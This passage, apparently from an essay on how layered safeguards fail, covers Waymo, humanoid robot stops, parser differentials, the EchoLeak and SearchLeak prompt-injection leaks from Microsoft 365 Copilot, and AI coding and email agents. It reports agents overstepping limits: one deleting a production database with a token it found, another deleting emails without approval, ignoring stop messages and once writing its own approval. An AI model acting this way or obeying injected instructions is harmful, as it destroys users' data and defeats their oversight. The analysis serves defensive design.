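or about one in six, which is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would have brought the chance down to 2%. The software could ask a second assistant whenever the remaining chance was too high, and keep the car stopped in the meantime. This would create more requests, which is expensive when assistants are already busy. The calculation also assumes that assistants make mistakes no more often in scenes that confuse the software, and low sun or a blocked camera could easily confuse both.

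The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems very likely, because the Waymo assistants without US licences work abroad and connections within the United States are faster. The office also asks why the car followed the advice, which is more important for the design of the system. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency has since added a March 25 incident, also in Austin, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

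Waymo cars had been passing school buses before January, partly because of a fault unrelated to remote assistance. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains that the driving software has features to keep a car out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

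The features for giving way already existed and had not caused this behaviour before. They ensured that the car would not obstruct a priority vehicle, but their safety around school buses depended on the assumption that the prediction software would not treat a bus loading children as a vehicle waiting to get past. The new prediction method broke that assumption. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

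Waymo also notes in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed buses. They are an important further layer, but they had to work in conditions that the traffic rule exists to prevent. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

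In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), began a formal review, called a recall query, of whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, though opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

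It is hard to judge the fix from this. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year after the fix to find more incidents, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had dropped. Waymo could also have repaired the fault it described and still had cars passing school buses for other reasons. In the January case, the car asked an assistant and got a wrong answer, which correcting the software's rules for giving way would not have prevented.

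Koopman, who is more critical, counts two failed fixes and says that, by a rough calculation, Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo has said its cars do better than people. Both comparisons depend on how many violations go unrecorded, and Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman thinks, as he does about the blackout, that a company should decide in advance what would make it suspend service. Such a rule would at least protect the public while engineers work out which layer is at fault.

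### Stopping safely

If no human answers a driverless car's request for guidance, or the connection fails, the car is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over to the side of the road. Several companies described this fallback to Senator Markey. His office points out that it assumes the car can get off the road without guidance, which may not be true if the car asked for guidance because it could not work out how to proceed.

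In the San Francisco blackout, many of the waiting cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Stopping guaranteed that a car would not drive into anything, but it prevented harm only on the assumption that nobody urgently needed the space. The emergency that made the cars stop also broke that assumption. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says that he called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be off the streets, and that the company complied.

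Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a "floor", or minimum standard, partly out of concern about how companies classify their cars. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, the level at which a car must reach a safe stop without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. A stricter definition would keep companies from counting every stationary car as safe, though it would not get a stuck car off the road.

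A rule that cars must always pull over would be dangerous too, as a crash in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. According to Cruise's recall report, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 6 metres.

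The pull-over manoeuvre guaranteed that a car would not block traffic after a minor collision. It relied on the assumption that nobody was under or in front of the car, and the collision-detection software broke that assumption when it misclassified the impact. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still after this kind of crash. Staying still was the correct fallback here, whereas in the blackout it would have been to move out of the way. A car needs an accurate picture of its surroundings to choose between these fallbacks, but it may be using a fallback because that picture is wrong.

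An emergency stop button guarantees that a robot's motors stop driving it, but this protects people only if the robot stays put without power. That assumption holds for a wheeled warehouse robot, which stays on its wheels. A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if an emergency stop cuts its power, it may fall on the person who pressed the button.

A falling humanoid robot can be roughly modelled as a uniform pole 1.7 m tall. If the pole topples from upright, its tip hits the ground at √(3gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the pole's height. That is about 7 m/s, compared with 1.5 m/s for the hypothetical warehouse robot at full speed. The figure is only a guide, because a real humanoid would partly fold at the knees and hips. The pole can also hit anyone within 1.7 m. A safety zone that engineers calculated from the robot's stopping distance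 would shrink almost to nothing when the robot stood still, although the robot could still fall just as far.

In 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, said that the humanoid industry did not even have the basic red-button emergency stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). She added that it can't simply copy the safety zones of wheeled warehouse robots, because a humanoid is useful for handling things and so has to make contact with its surroundings. Some manufacturers may have made progress since then.

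Existing safety standards were of limited help. According to a standards proposal published by the British Standards Institution, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. The standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025.

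ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It therefore makes explicit what an ordinary emergency stop leaves out, that cutting power can make a robot unstable. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots into their operations. As of June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which national experts review and comment on, so its requirements could still change.

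Engineers already have alternatives to cutting the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens to the power | What a balancing robot could do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | Go limp or lock its joints | The robot cannot fall on anyone |
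| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Crouch or sit down first | The motors, sensors and balance software still work |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | Stand still and keep its balance | The same, for as long as the robot stands |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. For a humanoid, category 1 is more promising, because the robot can lower itself to a stable position before it loses power. But if somebody presses the button because the balance software is malfunctioning, the robot would be relying on that same software to sit down safely. A controlled stop also takes time. If the robot's arm is pinning someone against a wall, even two seconds of continued power could cause serious injury. A designer could cut power to the arms at once and keep the legs powered until the robot is down, provided it can still balance with limp arms.

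Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would keep the robot from folding up, but it could still topple if it froze mid-step. A designer could use a controlled crouch as the normal response and locking brakes as a backup, but people would still need to stay out of falling range. Tech Briefs reported seeing Digit move containers inside a confined area at a trade show. Keeping people out of such an area protects them even if every stopping method fails, but it rules out most of the jobs alongside people that companies are developing humanoids to do.

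## Filters that read the same data differently

A filter usually checks a message, file or command, approves it and passes it on. If the next component reads the data differently, the system does something the filter did not approve.

Dates are a harmless example. Suppose that a warehouse has to inspect its robots' brakes within 30 days. A manager types in a date, and a checking program makes sure that it falls within the limit, reading the day first as people do in Britain. A calendar program then books the inspection, reading the month first as people do in the United States. On March 1, 2026, the checker would approve all four of these entries:

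| Entry | Checker's reading | Calendar's reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/03/2026 | March 3 | March 3 | Inspection in 2 days |
| 04/03/2026 | March 4 | April 3 | Inspection in 33 days |
| 05/03/2026 | March 5 | May 3 | Inspection in 63 days |
| 13/03/2026 | March 13 | No such month | Error |

Of the 365 dates in a year, 12 come out the same, 132 turn into a different date and 221 cause an error. The errors would soon expose the problem. But if the calendar's designers had made it swap the numbers whenever the month was above 12 to prevent these errors, those 221 dates would work too. A team that happened to test it only with dates after the 12th of the month would find nothing wrong.

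### Parser differentials

A parser turns raw input into a structure that other code can use. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues say a parser differential occurs when two or more components of a system interpret the same input differently. The idea comes from language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language. LangSec researchers advise developers to define that language with an explicit grammar, keep it simple and reject any input that doesn't fit before other code acts on it.

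In the basic model, two parsers accept the same valid input but build different parse trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of an input fit together. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) turned this into a method of attack that compares the two trees.

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, argue that the model is too narrow. Often the input is invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. In other cases the parsers build the same tree, but the programs interpret it differently. For example, a web address can contain two values for the same parameter. Go's standard web package returns the first value, and the Django web framework returns the last. Both projects document their choice, so neither has a bug, but a system has one if it checks requests with one and acts on them with the other.

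Android phones once had a more serious differential. One program verified an app's signature, and another installed the app. Apps arrive as ZIP archives, which may contain two files with the same name, and the two programs picked different ones. The verifier confirmed that the file it checked was genuine, but this protected the phone only on the assumption that the installer would use the same file. The installer used the other one, so an attacker could install unsigned code.

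### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this information by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack worked once Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, even if the employee had not opened it or clicked anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the safeguards that failed.

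A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It was meant to guarantee that an outsider's instructions would not reach the model, on the assumption that such instructions look different from ordinary correspondence. The classifier let this email through because it looked like a request to the employee, but the model acted on it. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data. More data would probably help, but the same sentence can be a normal request to a colleague and an instruction to a model, so a classifier may not be able to tell which it is from the wording alone.

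The next layer removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, so that nobody could send data to an attacker by clicking one. This protection depended on the assumption that the filter recognised every link the chat window would display. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a simple formatting language with several ways to write a link. The filter recognised only some of them, and the chat window displayed the others as working links, which makes this a parser differential in the strict sense.

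An employee would still have had to click the link, and a cautious one might not have. This human layer depended on the assumption that no data would leave without a click. But browsers load images automatically, and requesting an image sends its full address, including any data someone has put in it, to the server that hosts the image.

The last layer was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. Its protection against data leaks depended on the assumption that no permitted domain would fetch content from elsewhere. The browser contacted only a permitted domain, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched outside content on request and passed the data on to the outside server.

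*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which offer "hard guarantees" that a particular attack will fail. By this definition, the classifier was probabilistic and the domain list was deterministic. The list's guarantee held, but it covered only which servers the browser contacted, and the company needed a guarantee about where its data ended up.

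Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee afterwards. But this safeguard relied on the model to cite the email, and the email was already influencing what the model wrote.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers before the researchers published their findings in June, and it told Goldman that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. They relied on public information, so they can't confirm how the filters work internally.

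### SearchLeak and later leaks

In June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory on another leak, in the search feature of Copilot's enterprise version. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how the security company Varonis found it. The leak required an employee to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link could carry text for the search box. The designers had assumed Copilot would treat this text only as search terms, but the model also followed instructions in it.

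In SearchLeak, a sanitiser was supposed to make the browser show any formatting code in Copilot's answer as plain text. This design assumed that the browser would not act on the answer until the sanitiser had finished. But the sanitiser started only when the answer was complete, and the browser displayed each piece as it arrived, so it had already requested an image in the answer by then. EchoLeak got past a filter that did not recognise a link, whereas SearchLeak's sanitiser would have neutralised the image but ran too late.

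The domain list then failed for the same reason as in EchoLeak. Bing was a permitted domain, and its image search fetched a picture from an outside server. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and said there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

Microsoft had some warning about both weaknesses. Varonis had already used a link to give instructions to the consumer version of Copilot, a flaw that Microsoft patched in January 2026. The list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025 had more than two dozen entries, including Bing. Ravia's team had also found a second service that relayed requests, in SharePoint, although it worked only if the user accepted an invitation. By mid-2025, Microsoft knew that two permitted services broke the list's assumption, so it had reason to check the others.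 It may have checked and missed this one, because Bing is large and has many functions.

Varonis disclosed another Copilot leak in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. On December 3, the former Aim Security team, now at Cato Networks, published three more that again needed no click; Simonovich (2026) gives the team's account in *ReLeak*. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of them again sent data out through an image request that Bing relayed. Microsoft had patched all three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

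Microsoft's stated policy is to protect against variants of a reported flaw as well as the flaw itself. The second leak through Bing suggests this is hard to do by patching one filter at a time. A patch can add another kind of link to those a filter recognises, or it can stop one service from relaying requests. The system still depends on the filter recognising every kind of link and on no permitted service relaying requests.

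*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the ReLeak researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their employer sells protection against such attacks, and a run of discoveries may partly reflect how many people are looking, so it doesn't show that Copilot has become less safe. The problem also isn't limited to Microsoft. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that EchoLeak extended a kind of attack already seen in "a dozen different products". In his account, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

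### Making the readings agree

Using the same parser for the check and the action removes the differential. Android's developers eventually did this for app packages, according to Momot and colleagues. Sharing a parser is practical when one organisation controls both programs, but a bug in that parser affects both.

If two parsers have to remain, engineers can try to prove that they always agree. Whether this is possible depends on how complex the input language is. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, no general algorithm can determine whether two grammars accept the same inputs. Such an algorithm does exist for a simpler class, the deterministic context-free languages, which is one reason LangSec researchers want formats to stay within that class. *Certified Splitting* (2026) offers a check for a narrower task, dividing text into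 tokens, the small units a parser works with. The check decides whether two sets of token rules ever divide an input differently and produces an example if they do. No finite set of tests could rule out such a difference. But two programs can agree on an input's structure and disagree on its meaning. For example, Go and Django could each keep both values of a repeated setting but use different ones.

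Some evidence suggests that stricter parsing would prevent many flaws. Momot and colleagues examined 47 vulnerabilities reported in the encryption library OpenSSL over 18 months and estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. But they were judging their own proposals, and most of the 35 were not parser differentials.

None of this works for the EchoLeak classifier, because no grammar describes which English sentences a language model will obey. A developer could use the same model to screen the text, but text that misleads the model might also mislead it during screening. *CBCL* (2026) avoids the problem for messages between AI agents by restricting those messages to a simple formal language, but an office assistant can't restrict its users' email that way.

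Another remedy is to convert data to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each value, before checking it. The warehouse could store every date in year-month-day order, such as 2026-03-04, and have both programs use only the stored date. The conversion can still pick the wrong date if the manager's entry is ambiguous, but the checker and the calendar will use the same one, and the inspection will happen within 30 days.

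The later component must receive the converted version, and both components must use the same standard. Ali and Smith describe a case in which two web servers each converted addresses to a canonical form, but the forms differed, so the front server approved a request that reached a file it should have protected. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which two servers place the end of a message at different points because the second receives it unaltered. It proves that the parsers it covers will place the end at the same point if a message indicates its length in only one standard way. A front server could therefore reject messages that indicate their length in two ways, though this would also block some harmless messages from badly written software.

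Checking at the point of use means checking data immediately before a component acts on them, in the form it will use. Taler recommends that Microsoft sanitise Copilot's output this way, as the browser displays it. This would have closed the timing gap in SearchLeak. But a program that displays text piece by piece must then either check incomplete pieces, which can look harmless on their own, or hold text back until there is enough to judge. The relay needs a separate check, because the browser itself sends a request only to Bing. Microsoft has to either stop Bing from contacting unknown servers on behalf of such pages or take Bing off the list. For an agent's tool calls, some designs go further and require a proof before the call runs.

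These checks all examine what the data look like. A system can instead track where data came from. Microsoft's research design FIDES applies information-flow control, an established technique in which software labels data by source and sensitivity and keeps track of those labels as it processes the data. Suppose Copilot combines an outside email, labelled untrusted, with an internal budget, labelled confidential. Its answer gets both labels, and a rule can forbid the chat window from loading any image whose address the model wrote while using both documents. The rule does not require the system to recognise the malicious email or every kind of link.

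The labels have to be right, however. If an employee pastes text from an outside email into an internal document, a system that labels data by location may treat it as trusted. Software also cannot easily tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so a cautious system must give the whole answer the strictest label of anything the model saw. It would often block harmless images and links as a result. Reddy and Gujral suggest leaving outside content out of answers unless the user asks for it, but acknowledge that restricting such content makes the assistant less useful. Narrower access rights would limit how much any leak could expose, but an assistant that answers questions about someone's email has to be able to read it.

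## Limits on an agent that another layer does not enforce

An assistant that suggests which emails to delete has to read them, but it does not need the ability to delete them. People often give an agent both abilities and tell it not to delete anything. That instruction states a limit without enforcing it, like a sign telling forklift drivers to stay under 8 km/h when the engine has no governor to cap the speed. Software enforces a limit when the component that carries out an action blocks any request that exceeds it, whatever the reason for the request.

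Many limits on agents exist only as written instructions or someone's intentions. A developer may write in the prompt that the agent must wait for approval, or a company may have a procedure that requires a colleague to review risky changes. An engineer may create an access token (a secret code that lets a program use a service) for one purpose, even though the service accepts it for many others. Because agents often stay within such limits anyway, people can easily believe that something enforces them.

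### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a protected system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

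The operating system let only approved programs change files in that directory. This protected the bills on the assumption that an approved program would write there only for its own purposes, and the compiler broke that assumption by writing wherever a customer asked. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

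Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and the company and no way to indicate which it was using. More loosely, a confused deputy is a program with valid authority that uses it for a purpose its owner never approved. Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have good reasons to write there. He preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having access to that file.

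*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents in terms of a set R of permitted pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the salaries with its own administrative access.

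Longer chains make this harder to catch. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one email contains text that requests a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling, but not whether the user asked only for a summary.

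### PocketOS's production database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a separate test environment. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database, which held the live data.

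Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

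Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a token to one environment, but Abdelwahab says project tokens allow this. Their accounts are otherwise mostly compatible, because Abdelwahab's three kinds of token differ in where they work, while Crane wanted to limit what a token could do. A staging-only token would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he needed a token that worked in production, and Abdelwahab mentions no production token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Railway did have finer permissions, but they were for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

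Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The same deletion took effect at once through the API, the interface that programs use. The 48-hour window protected the data only on the assumption that deletions went through the dashboard, but the agent used the API. The API checked that the caller had a valid token and relied on the caller to delete the right volume. Deployment scripts, which delete what they were written to delete, had long used the API in this way, but this agent chose the deletion itself.

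PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A language model's later explanation of an action is not a reliable record of what caused it, although Crane calls this one a confession. The rule's wording is more informative because it refers to git commands, which manage versions of code, while the agent used a web request. A sensible reader would also apply the rule to deleting a database, but a filter that enforced it literally would have allowed the request.

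Limiting the agent to the authority of its user, Crane, would not have helped, because he was entitled to delete his own database. The incident therefore did not meet the formal condition for a confused deputy. The agent should have had less authority than Crane because its task needed less.

At first the backups seemed to be lost as well, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane.

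Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite. He says the customer got all its data back, but doesn't say which copy Railway used. Either way, a usable copy existed throughout the weekend, but PocketOS could not access it and had no answer from Railway about whether recovery was possible.

A similar dispute followed a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage had affected only a cost-tracking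 tool in one region. Amazon did not say in its reply what Kiro did, so the account of the deletion rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

By Amazon's description, the role was meant to limit what the engineer, and any tool the engineer used, could change. This assumed that somebody had configured the role correctly, but it had broader permissions than expected, Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Stack. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A person could have misused the same role, as Amazon says, but an engineer may never use the extra permissions, or even know about them, while an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try whatever works. "User error" can therefore describe the cause accurately and still leave out why agents make that error more dangerous.

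### An instruction lost in a summary

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued after three messages telling it to stop. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

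Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told the director OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". She had sent longer messages, such as "Stop don't do anything". If the readers were right, the software may have passed her messages to the model as ordinary text, which the model could ignore.

According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are short pieces of text unrelated to access tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that when an agent's history outgrows the window, the agent summarises it or keeps only part of it, and the model no longer receives whatever is discarded. According to OpenClaw's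 documentation page *Compaction*, its agent does this silently by default and keeps the full conversation on disk. A user can therefore scroll back to an instruction that the model no longer has.

On Yue's account, the agent would wait for approval only while her instruction stayed in the model's context, and compaction removed that instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and an inbox of 460 emails. They let the agent work until compaction, which produced 20 summaries, and continued from each one five times with a message such as "Keep going". The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

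The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations where the instruction had survived (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing (37%). The difference is large, although these percentages are less precise than they look because the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries.

Yue trusted the routine because she had used it on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. The emails in Wang and colleagues' inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, or 340 each, and compaction began at 100,000, so the agent would reach that point after roughly 290 emails. A test inbox with 50 emails of the same length would use 17,000 tokens, and the agent could process it every day for a year without compacting its context. Such a test would show only that the model follows an instruction it can still read.

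Forcing compaction in a small test might not have revealed the problem either. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, about 90% of such instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer survived as it grew.

Ordinary performance tests can also miss instructions lost in summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements for what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can finish a program without remembering which files it was supposed to leave untouched, so its score on the task may not change.

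Compaction is the more likely cause, as Yue says, although the agent's own account seems to contradict this. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent could have had the instruction all along and ignored it, as it did in two of Wang and colleagues' sessions. But her question would have reminded the model of the instruction, and the model may just have agreed with her. Only the summary that OpenClaw wrote could settle this.

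Developers can protect an instruction by keeping it outside the text that is compacted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. With deliberately aggressive compaction, violations rose from 0% to 30%. In a further test on three models, violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. They did not rise when it was in the system message, because the software preserved that message in full. Re-inserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to 0% in all seven models.

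Wang and colleagues had less success when they repeated the instruction straight after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session it wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. Preserving the instruction makes the model much more likely to obey it, but the email tool in this experiment would delete emails whether or not anyone had approved the deletion.

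### Enforcing the limit where the action happens

Four remedies would put the limit, or a way to recover from breaking it, outside the model:

| Remedy | At PocketOS | In Yue's inbox | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A token for domains could not delete a volume | Read-only access would allow suggestions but no deletions | The agent cannot get hold of a broader credential |
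| Approval outside the model | Railway would hold the request until a person confirmed it | Software would hold each deletion until Yue confirmed it | The person can tell what the action will do |
| The same safeguards on every route | The API would have the dashboard's 48-hour delay | Every way of deleting an email would need approval | Engineers know all the routes |
| Reversible deletion | PocketOS could undo the deletion itself | Yue could recover emails from the trash | Somebody notices in time |

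Narrow credentials are the best protection where they fit, because they work even if the model misunderstands its task and nobody is watching. They can be awkward to set up. Yue's agent was archiving email in other accounts when she asked it to look at a new one, so she would have needed different permissions for each account. The agent must also have no access to broader credentials. A staging token would not have helped in the PocketOS case while the agent could read a file containing the more powerful token.

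Railway recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens, keeps them off the user's disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. This removes the stray token, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that it is impossible for an agent "to go rogue" with this service.

Approval is more flexible, because the agent can keep a dangerous ability but use it only when a person agrees. OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* describes a check on the machine that runs the agent's commands. Compaction cannot erase this check, because the check is not part of the model's context. The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent running commands to search and clear the inbox, so this kind of check could have stopped it. But the documented default on a user's own machine is to run commands without asking. It is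 unclear what settings Yue had or what the defaults were in February.

An approval check can also permit more than the user intended. OpenClaw users can list programs that may run without approval. If a user lists an email program so that the agent can search mail without asking, the agent can also delete mail without asking, unless the entry also restricts the program's arguments. This is the same mistake as creating a token for managing domains that can also delete volumes. Formal rules on tool calls can make such limits more precise, but someone still has to decide what the limits should be.

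A person can also approve the wrong thing. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent had apparently misidentified it as a staging volume. If the agent had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, an engineer might well have agreed. To prevent this, the confirmation screen would need to show the volume's name and environment from Railway's records instead of the agent's description.

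Crane proposes that the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An agent can also type the name, and one with access to the user's email could confirm its own request. On Macs, OpenClaw tries to prevent agents from approving their own requests by hiding its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocking the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. According to its documentation, these measures do not cover browser automation or other companies' control software.

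If Yue had to confirm hundreds of deletions one by one, she would probably stop reading the requests. She could instead approve a whole list at once, provided the software then deleted only the emails on that list. OpenClaw similarly refuses to run a script that has changed since the user approved it.

Engineers can cover every route by building the safeguard into the component that performs the deletion, so that the dashboard, the API and any later interface all use it. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. Scripts that relied on immediate deletion may need changes, and Railway has to store unwanted data for two more days, but these drawbacks are small compared with losing a production database.

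Reversible deletion is useful even when the other three fail, because nobody has to recognise the mistake beforehand. It cannot undo a payment or recall an email, and it does not keep a service running while engineers restore the data. It works only if the agent cannot empty the trash or shorten the delay before permanent deletion, and if that delay is long enough for someone to notice the loss. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon and noticed quickly, but a company that found out on Monday morning would have missed a 48-hour deadline for recovery.

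## Guarantees that expire when another component changes

The compiler in Hardy's story was correct until somebody gave it permission to write to another directory. Its code didn't change, so nobody had a reason to test it again. Many guarantees expire this way. Engineers establish that a layer works with the components around it, one of those components changes, and the layer keeps relying on an assumption that is no longer true.

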